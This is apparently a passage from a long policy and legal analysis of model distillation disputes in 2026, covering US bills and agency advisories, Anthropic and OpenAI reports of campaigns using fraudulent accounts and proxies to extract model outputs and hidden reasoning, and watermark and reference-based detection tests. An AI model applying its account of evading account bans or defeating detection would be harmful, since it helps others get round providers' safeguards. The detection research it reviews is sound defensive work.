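The companies mainly object to a rival saving money by using their work, and unfair competition law comes closest to addressing this. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a competitor's fresh reports and selling them to its own newspapers, although nobody could own the news itself. Distillation clearly resembles this copying, but later courts have mostly confined the rule to information that loses its value within hours, whereas Claude's working for the divisors of 360 will be just as useful next year. A broader claim would also meet the same preemption defence as a contract claim, and would be weaker against it because there would be no promise to enforce.

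A Chinese court has gone further in protecting models. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, sued the company behind a competing camera app over a filter that turns people into cartoon characters. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protected the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. The precedent would help a company whose weights had leaked, but it would help much less against a student model trained only on another model's answers, because that student has its own parameters.

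### Theft or unlawful access?

Many people in Washington still call distillation theft. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with the United States. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* repeats an earlier congressional finding that DeepSeek very probably used "unlawful model distillation techniques" on OpenAI's models.

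The bill's supporters make a mainly economic case. Representative Pat Harrigan told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China could stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, wait for American investment to falter, and then overtake. The figures are Harrigan's own, and nobody has shown that China is following such a plan. The worry about incentives is still reasonable, because investors will pay less for research if competitors can get most of the benefit for much less money.

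Sokhansanj replies that theft requires something to steal, and that none of the usual candidates qualifies. Not every breach of a website's terms can be theft, or the word would have no limit. He argues that the wrong lies in using false identities and proxies and evading bans. AI companies have themselves relied on open-source software, published research and other people's writing, and they learn from one another. Elon Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill each other's models.

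Sokhansanj also questions how much distillation achieves. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers some boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Neither could measure the effect. A few carefully chosen exchanges could also improve a model more than millions of routine ones, so the comparison with MiniMax is suggestive at most.

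Sokhansanj's legal argument is stronger, but it does not remove the economic complaint. Anthropic loses the same business whether a rival got Claude's answers through false accounts or from Alder's public dataset, and a rule about access can prevent only the false accounts. The remedy also depends on how the wrong is defined. If the wrong is the lie that opened the account, the person who lied should be liable and the finished model can stay on the market. Those who regard the model itself as stolen goods will want to keep it out of the country.

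### The comparison with fair use

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department intervened in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers had brought against OpenAI. According to Klaassen's *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026), the department argued in its brief that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, meaning a use that needs no permission, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". It also warned that making companies license everything would give an advantage to foreign adversaries who face no such burden. Eight days later, US security agencies accused six Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of systematically taking the capabilities of American models (The New Indian Express, *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*, 2026). Klaassen argues that Washington cannot consistently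 hold both positions.

On copyright alone, the publishers have a stronger case than the AI companies, because journalists wrote the articles and the publishers own them, while nobody owns most of what Claude writes. Anyone who accepts training on protected text without permission should find it easier to accept training on unprotected text.

The reply is that the Chinese laboratories are accused of deception, while the publishers' case is about copying. Fair use concerns what people do with a work and does not entitle them to gain access to a service by deception. The court that accepted Anthropic's fair-use defence of its training on books made a similar distinction. According to Fudan University, the court still let the authors pursue claims over roughly 7 million pirated copies.

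This reply is reasonable, but it has implications the US government may not want to accept. An American company whose crawler ignores a website's ban on automated collection has broken a rule much as Alder did, and one that disguises its crawler to get past a block has done something similar to what the agencies condemned. The reply also cannot justify the penalties Congress is considering for foreign customers that use their real names, pay their bills and train a model anyway.

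Market harm is another difference that favours the AI companies. Fair use depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original, and a chatbot trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude more directly than a chatbot competes with a newspaper. But a court would consider that harm only if somebody held a copyright in the answers. A government could consistently let developers train on anything they obtain honestly and forbid them from using deception to obtain more, as long as it applied the same rule to American web crawlers.

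### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Its central charge, quoted by Fudan University, was that entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns through proxy accounts. Kratsios promised to share information with US companies, work with them on defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, as Sokhansanj notes. The State Department told its embassies to raise the matter with other governments.

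None of this made distillation illegal. The main attempt to legislate is a U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). The version Representative Bill Huizenga introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The person must also have got round an access control, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically prohibit using outputs or interactions to train another model.

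Under the last of these conditions, a breach of contract alone is enough. Suppose Alder were based in Toronto. Because it used its own name and paid for its API account, Sokhansanj would see no unlawful access, but Alder would still have carried out an attack under the bill. The bill applies to any "foreign person" who does this, wherever they live, although it also singles out companies from China, Russia and other countries of concern. The real Alder is Californian and would be exempt. Cedar sent no requests to Claude, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if it were foreign. The words "improve" and "interactions" would cover a foreign company that used Claude only as a judge model.

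The bill also makes proof easier. Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and timing, a focus on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. They would not have to show that any answer entered a training set. This evidence may be sufficient for an agency deciding whom to watch, but it is a weak basis for sanctions, because a company running a large benchmark test might send requests in much the same pattern.

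Under the bill, the State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to put later offenders on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what US companies may export to them. The president could also freeze property under US jurisdiction. The same penalties would apply to foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to barred users. The bill exempts services that disguise people's location to let them use the internet freely.

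The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Huizenga then tried to add it to a larger measure through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

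The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost $35 million over 2026–2031 and need the equivalent of five extra full-time staff. The office expects US businesses to lose little income because the sanctions would affect few people or entities. That may be optimistic, because the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. Sanctions on one large developer could therefore affect many American companies that build on its models.

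In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super partly on K3's reasoning traces. If the accusation is true, an American company has learned indirectly from Fable through a model that anyone could download. NVIDIA would not be an attacker under H.R. 8283, but if the president froze Moonshot's property, US companies, including NVIDIA, could no longer do business with Moonshot.

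According to Zhou, Commerce had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, and Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025, but on other grounds. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. A laboratory that already uses false accounts will not lose its access by being listed under its real name.

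Export law might offer a more direct route. In a June 2026 letter, Commerce treated API access to an AI model as a controlled "release". On that reading, a foreign developer could break export law by using a covered model without a licence, whatever it did with the answers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that this contradicts Commerce's long-standing position that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Commerce stated that position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, issued a rule on remote access on 15 November, but it covers advanced chips and servers and does not resolve this disagreement.

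| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Promises shared information and explores penalties | Issued in April; no comprehensive executive policy had followed by mid-October |
| H.R. 8283 | Public list of attackers, export restrictions, frozen property | Through committee in April; not law in mid-November |
| Entity List | Restricts US exports to named companies | No listing for distillation by mid-October |
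| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | New House bill in October |

The last of these, which Harrigan and George Whitesides sponsor, is the mildest. Johnson notes that the standards agency NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

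### Sharing information among competitors

Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. This can help them detect a developer that spreads its requests across all three services, since its use may look ordinary on each one.

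However, these companies are competitors, so antitrust law limits what they can do together. Suppose Anthropic bans an account and tells OpenAI which payment card and network addresses it used. If OpenAI checks its own records and makes its own decision, this resembles how banks fight fraud. If the two companies agree that neither will serve Birch, which sells a cheaper chatbot, they begin to look like established firms shutting out a newcomer. The danger is greater because their terms are so broad that almost any rival that trains on their outputs is in breach.

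Sokhansanj favours a narrow antitrust safe harbour or official guidance, perhaps based on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. When he wrote, Congress had extended that exemption only to 30 September 2026. It is also unclear how well an exemption designed for cyberattacks would apply to a customer who paid for an account and broke the terms. H.R. 8283 would instead have companies report to the Commerce Department in confidence. The Congressional Budget Office expects Commerce to pass on warnings to other US developers. Companies would then have less need to talk to each other directly. The House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending better sharing of threat information in late November.

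### China's response

Chinese officials and commentators mostly reject the accusations. China's embassy in Washington called those made in April "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to SC Media. In June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba, the state newspaper *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted the former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic in the AI race.

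A Fudan University article accuses the United States of a double standard, since Stanford's Alpaca also learned from an OpenAI model and Americans treated it as research. The comparison has some force, although Alpaca's makers said openly what they had done and barred commercial use. The article's other example is weaker. Anysphere, an American company, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after outside developers found the Kimi name in its software. Anysphere disclosed this poorly, but Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic has not published Claude's.

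Beijing's position hardened over the summer. In late July it accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). By September it was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

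## What access logs and admissions show

The accusations that Beijing rejects rest mainly on records that American AI companies keep about their own customers. An access log lists the requests a service received, usually with the account, the time, the network address and the text sent and received. Companies and governments cite these logs to support four claims: that someone received the teacher's outputs (access), that a particular company was behind the account (identity), that this company trained a model on the outputs (use in training), and that the training changed what the model can do (effect on the student). The evidence is good for access and weaker for each claim after it.

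In the imaginary case of Alder, a company that trained a chatbot on 50,000 of Claude's answers, Anthropic's log would prove access, and the account records would prove identity because Alder used its own name and paid its own bills. But any complaint about the finished chatbot depends on proof that the answers were used in training. The log can't provide that proof, because it would look the same if Alder had used the answers to test a customer-service tool and then deleted them. Only Alder could measure how the answers affected the chatbot, by training it again without them and comparing the two versions.

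### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through network addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. The technical details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic says it is highly confident in these links, and evidence of this kind can be very strong, but outsiders can't verify them because Anthropic published none of the underlying records.

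Of the three cases, MiniMax offers the strongest evidence that Claude's outputs were used in training. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was working on, and could compare the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Benchmarking rivals could also explain the quick switch, but it would hardly require millions of exchanges.

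DeepSeek's requests were fewer but more revealing. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's file of grades would contain none of Claude's phrasing, but Anthropic's log would contain every answer Claude graded, because DeepSeek had to send them. Grading is therefore easier to recognise in the teacher's log than in the student's training data. Grading requests still don't prove training, since a developer who only wants to measure a model's progress sends much the same ones.

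The figure of 150,000 is far smaller than MiniMax's 13 million, but it is more than twice the number of answer pairs DeepSeek used to train its own reward model for helpfulness.

### The larger campaigns

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign, which Uren (2026), in a newsletter for Lawfare, dates from 22 April to 5 June. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's figures at the time were 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges. By September the numbers had grown again. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes activity by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages below make them easier to compare.

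| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

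The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods and are hard to reconcile. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba must have averaged more than 2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is possible, because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Alternatively, Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba after June, but it does not say which explanation is correct.

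The number of exchanges can also differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may only have served the customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, so several may correspond to a single example. A security executive told CyberScoop that with Alibaba's volume "the goal was clearly replication". That volume rules out casual use, but Moonshot's traffic shows that a company can also send many requests to serve its customers.

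The substitution itself matters for responsibility, because a bank that had chosen Kimi after careful testing might have received answers from Claude, with no way to tell. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to some of its own customers, and that the requests both companies forwarded to Anthropic contained sensitive information about the people and firms that had sent them.

Anthropic made much stronger claims about use in training in September than in February. It stated as fact that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but did not explain how it knew, and such a claim normally has to be an inference.

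SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, is a partial exception. Its engineers had Claude write the software for their distillation project, then start and monitor the training runs. If that is right, Anthropic's log recorded part of the training itself, which is better evidence than even a large number of suspicious questions. SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them as some of its training material. A log of SenseTime's own requests would not have shown it receiving those answers. Anthropic seems to have learned of them only because SenseTime also used Claude for programming.

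### OpenAI's reports

In February, OpenAI told the US House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work. OpenAI also said that Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. That last statement is about what the outputs could do, and a laboratory can hold useful outputs without training on them. Uren notes that Google complained of similar campaigns the same month.

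On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to collect reasoning that its models normally withhold. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern, and by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000. The users on 24 and 25 July sent an average of four requests each, so most of their accounts would have looked unremarkable on their own, and the case for coordination comes from the similarity of the requests.

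OpenAI wrote only that the activity was "consistent with" adversarial distillation. It linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but said it could not tell whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link. When asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons", a reasonable concern because a detailed explanation would help the next group avoid detection.

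*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) left out some of this caution. It reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's models, but OpenAI had claimed that people connected with Moonshot ran part of a campaign to collect reasoning. OpenAI's published figures cannot show whether Moonshot trained a model on any of that reasoning.

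### Kimi K3 and the US agencies

The White House's July accusation is that one specific model, Kimi K3, learned from another, Fable, so it needs evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers said this evidence was missing, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Those innovations are a weak defence, because a developer can design a new kind of model and still train it on another model's answers.

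Anthropic's September report supports the accusation less than one might expect. In its account of Moonshot, Anthropic says most of the forwarded requests in the ten-day sample went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and doesn't mention Fable or K3. Anthropic may have had reasons to leave them out, but its published evidence doesn't establish the link between them.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the broadest accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also repeat the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Intelligence agencies can obtain evidence that access logs don't contain,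 such as conversations between a company's engineers, but these three haven't published any.

Readers can check part of the advisory against public release dates. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. It then released updates under the same names, so the table gives the first version of V3 or R1 released after each listed model.

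| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 (24 March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
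| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 14 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (1 December 2025) |

The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not released models under those names, so the agencies may mean small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

At least eight of the twelve models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1, so they cannot have helped to train it. Later versions account for much of the discrepancy, since R1-0528 could have learned from Claude 3.7 and V3.2 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after mid-2025, so either the list or the period is wrong. The agencies also describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025", which suggests that they meant the original version.

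Most likely, somebody merged reports about several versions under two familiar names. That would be careless, but the underlying reports could still be true. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The release dates weaken that argument, because the figure is for the original V3 and most of the listed models came out too late to have made V3 cheaper to train.

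The agencies make similar errors elsewhere. They say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only a later version of M2 could have benefited. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may train on its outputs.

### What the accused say

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. It answered the K3 accusation by insisting that China's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). On 9 September the Commerce Ministry said the agencies' charges had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of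 Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Neither reply addresses the specific claims about accounts and staff. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before the site published its article on K3.

When the journal *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. The denial covers only OpenAI's models and the original R1, so it does not conflict with Anthropic's figures for 2026.

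### What Musk and others have admitted

Unlike an access log, an admission can prove that a company trained on a rival's outputs. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed Elon Musk on whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly", according to the exchange that Interconnects quotes from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk was under oath and had nothing to gain by admitting it, so his answer is better evidence of such training than millions of logged exchanges.

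The admission is poor evidence on everything else, because Musk did not say which models xAI had used, how much it took or what difference this made. "Partly" might refer to a few experiments or to a main ingredient of xAI's models. His remark that AI companies generally distil one another is weaker evidence, because he was in no position to know what happens inside most other companies and the remark made xAI's conduct look normal.

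Other American developers partly support his account. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that the Olmo models, which he helped build at the Allen Institute for AI, learned from a mixture of open and closed models. He thinks most start-ups and research groups have done something similar with Claude, GPT or Gemini. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent example of a company losing access for it. The companies Anthropic names in its two reports are all Chinese, but the clearest admissions come from Americans. The logs that companies choose to publish are therefore a poor guide to which developers distil other developers' models.

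| Case | Access | Identity | Use in training | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Counted | Specific grounds, records unpublished | Inferred, most convincingly for MiniMax | Not measured |
| Anthropic, September | Counted for five companies | Attributed with high confidence, records unpublished | Asserted, with the best grounds for SenseTime | Not measured |
| OpenAI, September | Counted | Claimed for a core cluster, grounds unpublished | Not shown | Not measured |
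| White House on Kimi K3 | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Not measured |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Asserted in round numbers | Asserted | Asserted, with errors in the dates | Inferred from scale |
| Musk's testimony | Implied | Admitted | Admitted | Not stated |

### How much distillation contributes

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development work, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because scale measures access, and a company can collect a great deal of material that helps only a little. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's AI industry.

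The companies' effort is better evidence that distillation helps. Alibaba would not have carried out 151 million exchanges, nor would MiniMax have redirected its traffic within a day, unless their engineers expected a real benefit. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic has an interest in that result and gives no figures, but the result fits what DeepSeek found when it trained small models on R1's traces. However, small models have more to learn from a stronger teacher, so the gain for a model already close to the best could be much smaller.

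CNAS (2026) argues that even a modest boost can matter, because Chinese developers keep what they gain from each generation of American models and build on it. It worries most about the point when AI begins to speed up AI research, and notes that MiniMax already credits its M2.7 model with helping in its own training.

Sokhansanj was doubtful because DeepSeek had built some of China's strongest models with only 150,000 exchanges. The September figures weaken part of this argument, because Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July as it had reported in February. But exchanges from July 2026 cannot explain the quality of models that DeepSeek released earlier, so his argument still holds for those models, at least with respect to Claude. Anthropic's logs don't show what DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI or Google.

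Lambert, who is often placed on the sceptical side, doubts that the effect of distillation can be measured easily, because modern training has so many stages that it's hard to say how much of the result came from a given teacher. He doesn't claim the effect is small. He wants American companies to stop others from extracting hidden reasoning, because he thinks this would help preserve the US lead. In Interconnects he also reports the investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies which depend on distillation may never learn to take the lead themselves. If Xu is right, and distillation is the core of China's strategy as the agencies say, American companies would have less reason to worry about being overtaken.

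On the published evidence, "critical core" is an overstatement. Distillation probably gives these companies useful help with reasoning and coding, and may save them months of work, but nobody has separated its contribution from that of their own data, engineering and computing power. Moonshot could measure that contribution by training a version of K3 without any material from American models. Outsiders can only examine the released K3. A clear trace of Claude in it would be evidence that Moonshot had used Claude's outputs, but it wouldn't show how much they had helped.

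## Tests for whether a model was trained on another's outputs

Several tests can check a finished model for signs that it was trained on a teacher model's outputs, without help from the developer who trained it. In controlled experiments, the best tests identify the right teacher almost every time. But one of the strongest fails completely when the teacher's reasoning is hidden, as it is in many leading American models. The published error rates also come from small groups of models.

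### Null hypotheses, p-values and false alarms

Each test starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect model is innocent, meaning that its developer trained it without the teacher's outputs. The tester computes a score that should be higher for a student than for an innocent model. The p-value is the probability that an innocent model would score at least as high as the suspect did. If it falls below a threshold fixed in advance, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent models that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of students that it flags.

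Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, use the simplest way of getting a p-value, which is to score a group of models known to be innocent and see where the suspect ranks among them:

p = (1 + innocent models scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + all innocent models)

With 50 innocent models, a suspect that outscores all of them gets a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. If two of them match it, the p-value rises to 3/51, or about 0.06. To reach 0.001, the tester would need at least 999 innocent models.

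A p-value of 0.02 means that about 2 per cent of innocent models would produce evidence at least this strong, not that there is a 2 per cent chance that the developer is innocent. The result also depends on which innocent models are used for comparison. If none of them was trained on AI-written text, the test can't rule out that the suspect model picked up the teacher model's traits from the web.

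### Watermarks that pass to the student

A developer can prepare for a dispute by watermarking its model's text. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that only someone with a secret key can check. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on the watermarked text picks up the pattern.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a watermark from Meta. Before the model writes a token, TextSeal combines the key with the last few tokens to give each candidate a number R between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives a token probability p, TextSeal computes

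R^(1/p)

and writes the token with the highest result. Suppose the next word in a solution to the divisor problem could be "so" (probability 0.5), "thus" (0.3) or "hence" (0.2), and their R values are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The results are 0.36, 0.70 and 0.03, so the model writes "thus". Averaged over all possible keys, each word still appears as often as the model's own probabilities imply, so a reader notices nothing. A tester with the key can recompute R for every word and add up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per word, whereas this "thus" scores 2.3.

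The same key and the same preceding words always produce the same numbers, so "Thus" is favored whenever that phrase comes up. A student model trained on enough of the text learns the preference. TextSeal switches at random between two keys so that the model doesn't give the same answer every time, which makes detection slightly less reliable.

Sander and colleagues had a watermarked 14-billion-parameter teacher solve 5,000 maths problems and kept the 2,352 reasoning traces that passed their quality checks. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on these traces improved from 64.5 to 79.9 per cent on a standard set of school maths problems. The researchers then ran the traces through the student, recorded its most likely next token at each point, and scored those predictions with the watermark key. They counted each repeated phrase only once, because a student can copy a favoured word from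 earlier in the trace without having learned to favour it. The test gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

That number is so small partly because the researchers scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions for each of the three watermarks, enough to make even a slight bias unmistakable. The number doesn't measure how much the student gained from the teacher. The test needs the original traces and a student that the tester can run on them, so it suits open-weight models best.

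A watermark also needs some freedom in the choice of words. A model can choose between "so" and "thus", but if the answer to a problem is 24, it has to write "24". A judge model that returns only a 1 or a 0 has almost no room for a watermark, so this method would be little help against a developer who used Claude only for grading.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the mark into the model's weights. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. They secretly chose three experts and a quarter of the vocabulary, then trained those experts to favour the chosen words. To check a text, the owner replays it through its own copy of the model, finds the points where the three experts would have been active, and counts how often a favoured word follows. It compares that count with what an unmarked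 copy would have produced.

The researchers had the marked models continue 40,000 snippets of web text, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, on the continuations. The detector flagged 79.2 per cent of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1 per cent when it was a small DeepSeek model. For control students trained on text from unmarked versions of the same teachers, the rates were 1.4 and 1.3 per cent. To run the test, the teacher's owner needs only some of the suspect model's writing, not access to the model.

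These rates are for single texts. Twenty texts from such a student would produce about 16 flags, against an average of 0.3 from an innocent model, so a tester with many texts should detect such students considerably more than 80 per cent of the time. But false alarms may cluster, because an innocent model that often uses the favoured words could set off the detector repeatedly. When te Lintelo and colleagues had innocent models always choose the most probable next token, false alarms rose to as much as 5.5 per cent.

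*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use flagged texts to decide whether a model was trained on another's outputs. The owner trains its model to phrase conclusions in one field, such as medical diagnosis, using private sentence structures, then asks a suspect model 100 questions in that field. Trials on unmarked models suggest that a model not trained on the marked outputs will match one of the structures in at most 2.95 per cent of its answers. The owner claims that the suspect model was trained on its outputs only if more than 22 answers match, which should keep the risk of a false claim below one in 1,000. A student model exceeded that threshold even when only 5 per cent of its distillation data came from the marked field. The estimated risk depends on the 2.95 per cent limit holding for every model not trained on the marked outputs, and the limit could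 fail for a developer whose own data in that field happened to favour the same structures.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Most suspected teachers carried no watermark that anyone has disclosed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They give public questions to several candidate teachers and measure how well both versions predict each teacher's answers. The measure is the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A teacher's score is

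loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

Suppose that between two versions of a model, the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 0.90 to 0.60, while the loss on teacher B's falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The later version still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because they are simpler. But its loss has fallen by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's, which suggests that it was trained on A's.

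The test depends on having the student's earlier version. When Rawat and colleagues used only how well the finished student predicted each teacher's outputs, they never identified the right teacher for students of Qwen-3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) help explain why. They traced individual sentences from distilled models and found many that the teacher and the original student were about equally likely to produce. Training had made these sentences more common, but they are weak evidence of which model was the teacher.

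Rawat and colleagues compared student models with their earlier versions and identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 of their own students. They also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for each of seven public models known to have learned from it. In one experiment, they could identify the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 examples. But when they hid R1's reasoning traces and compared only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. This is a serious problem for testing whether a model learned from a closed reasoning model, unless the teacher's own developer runs the test.

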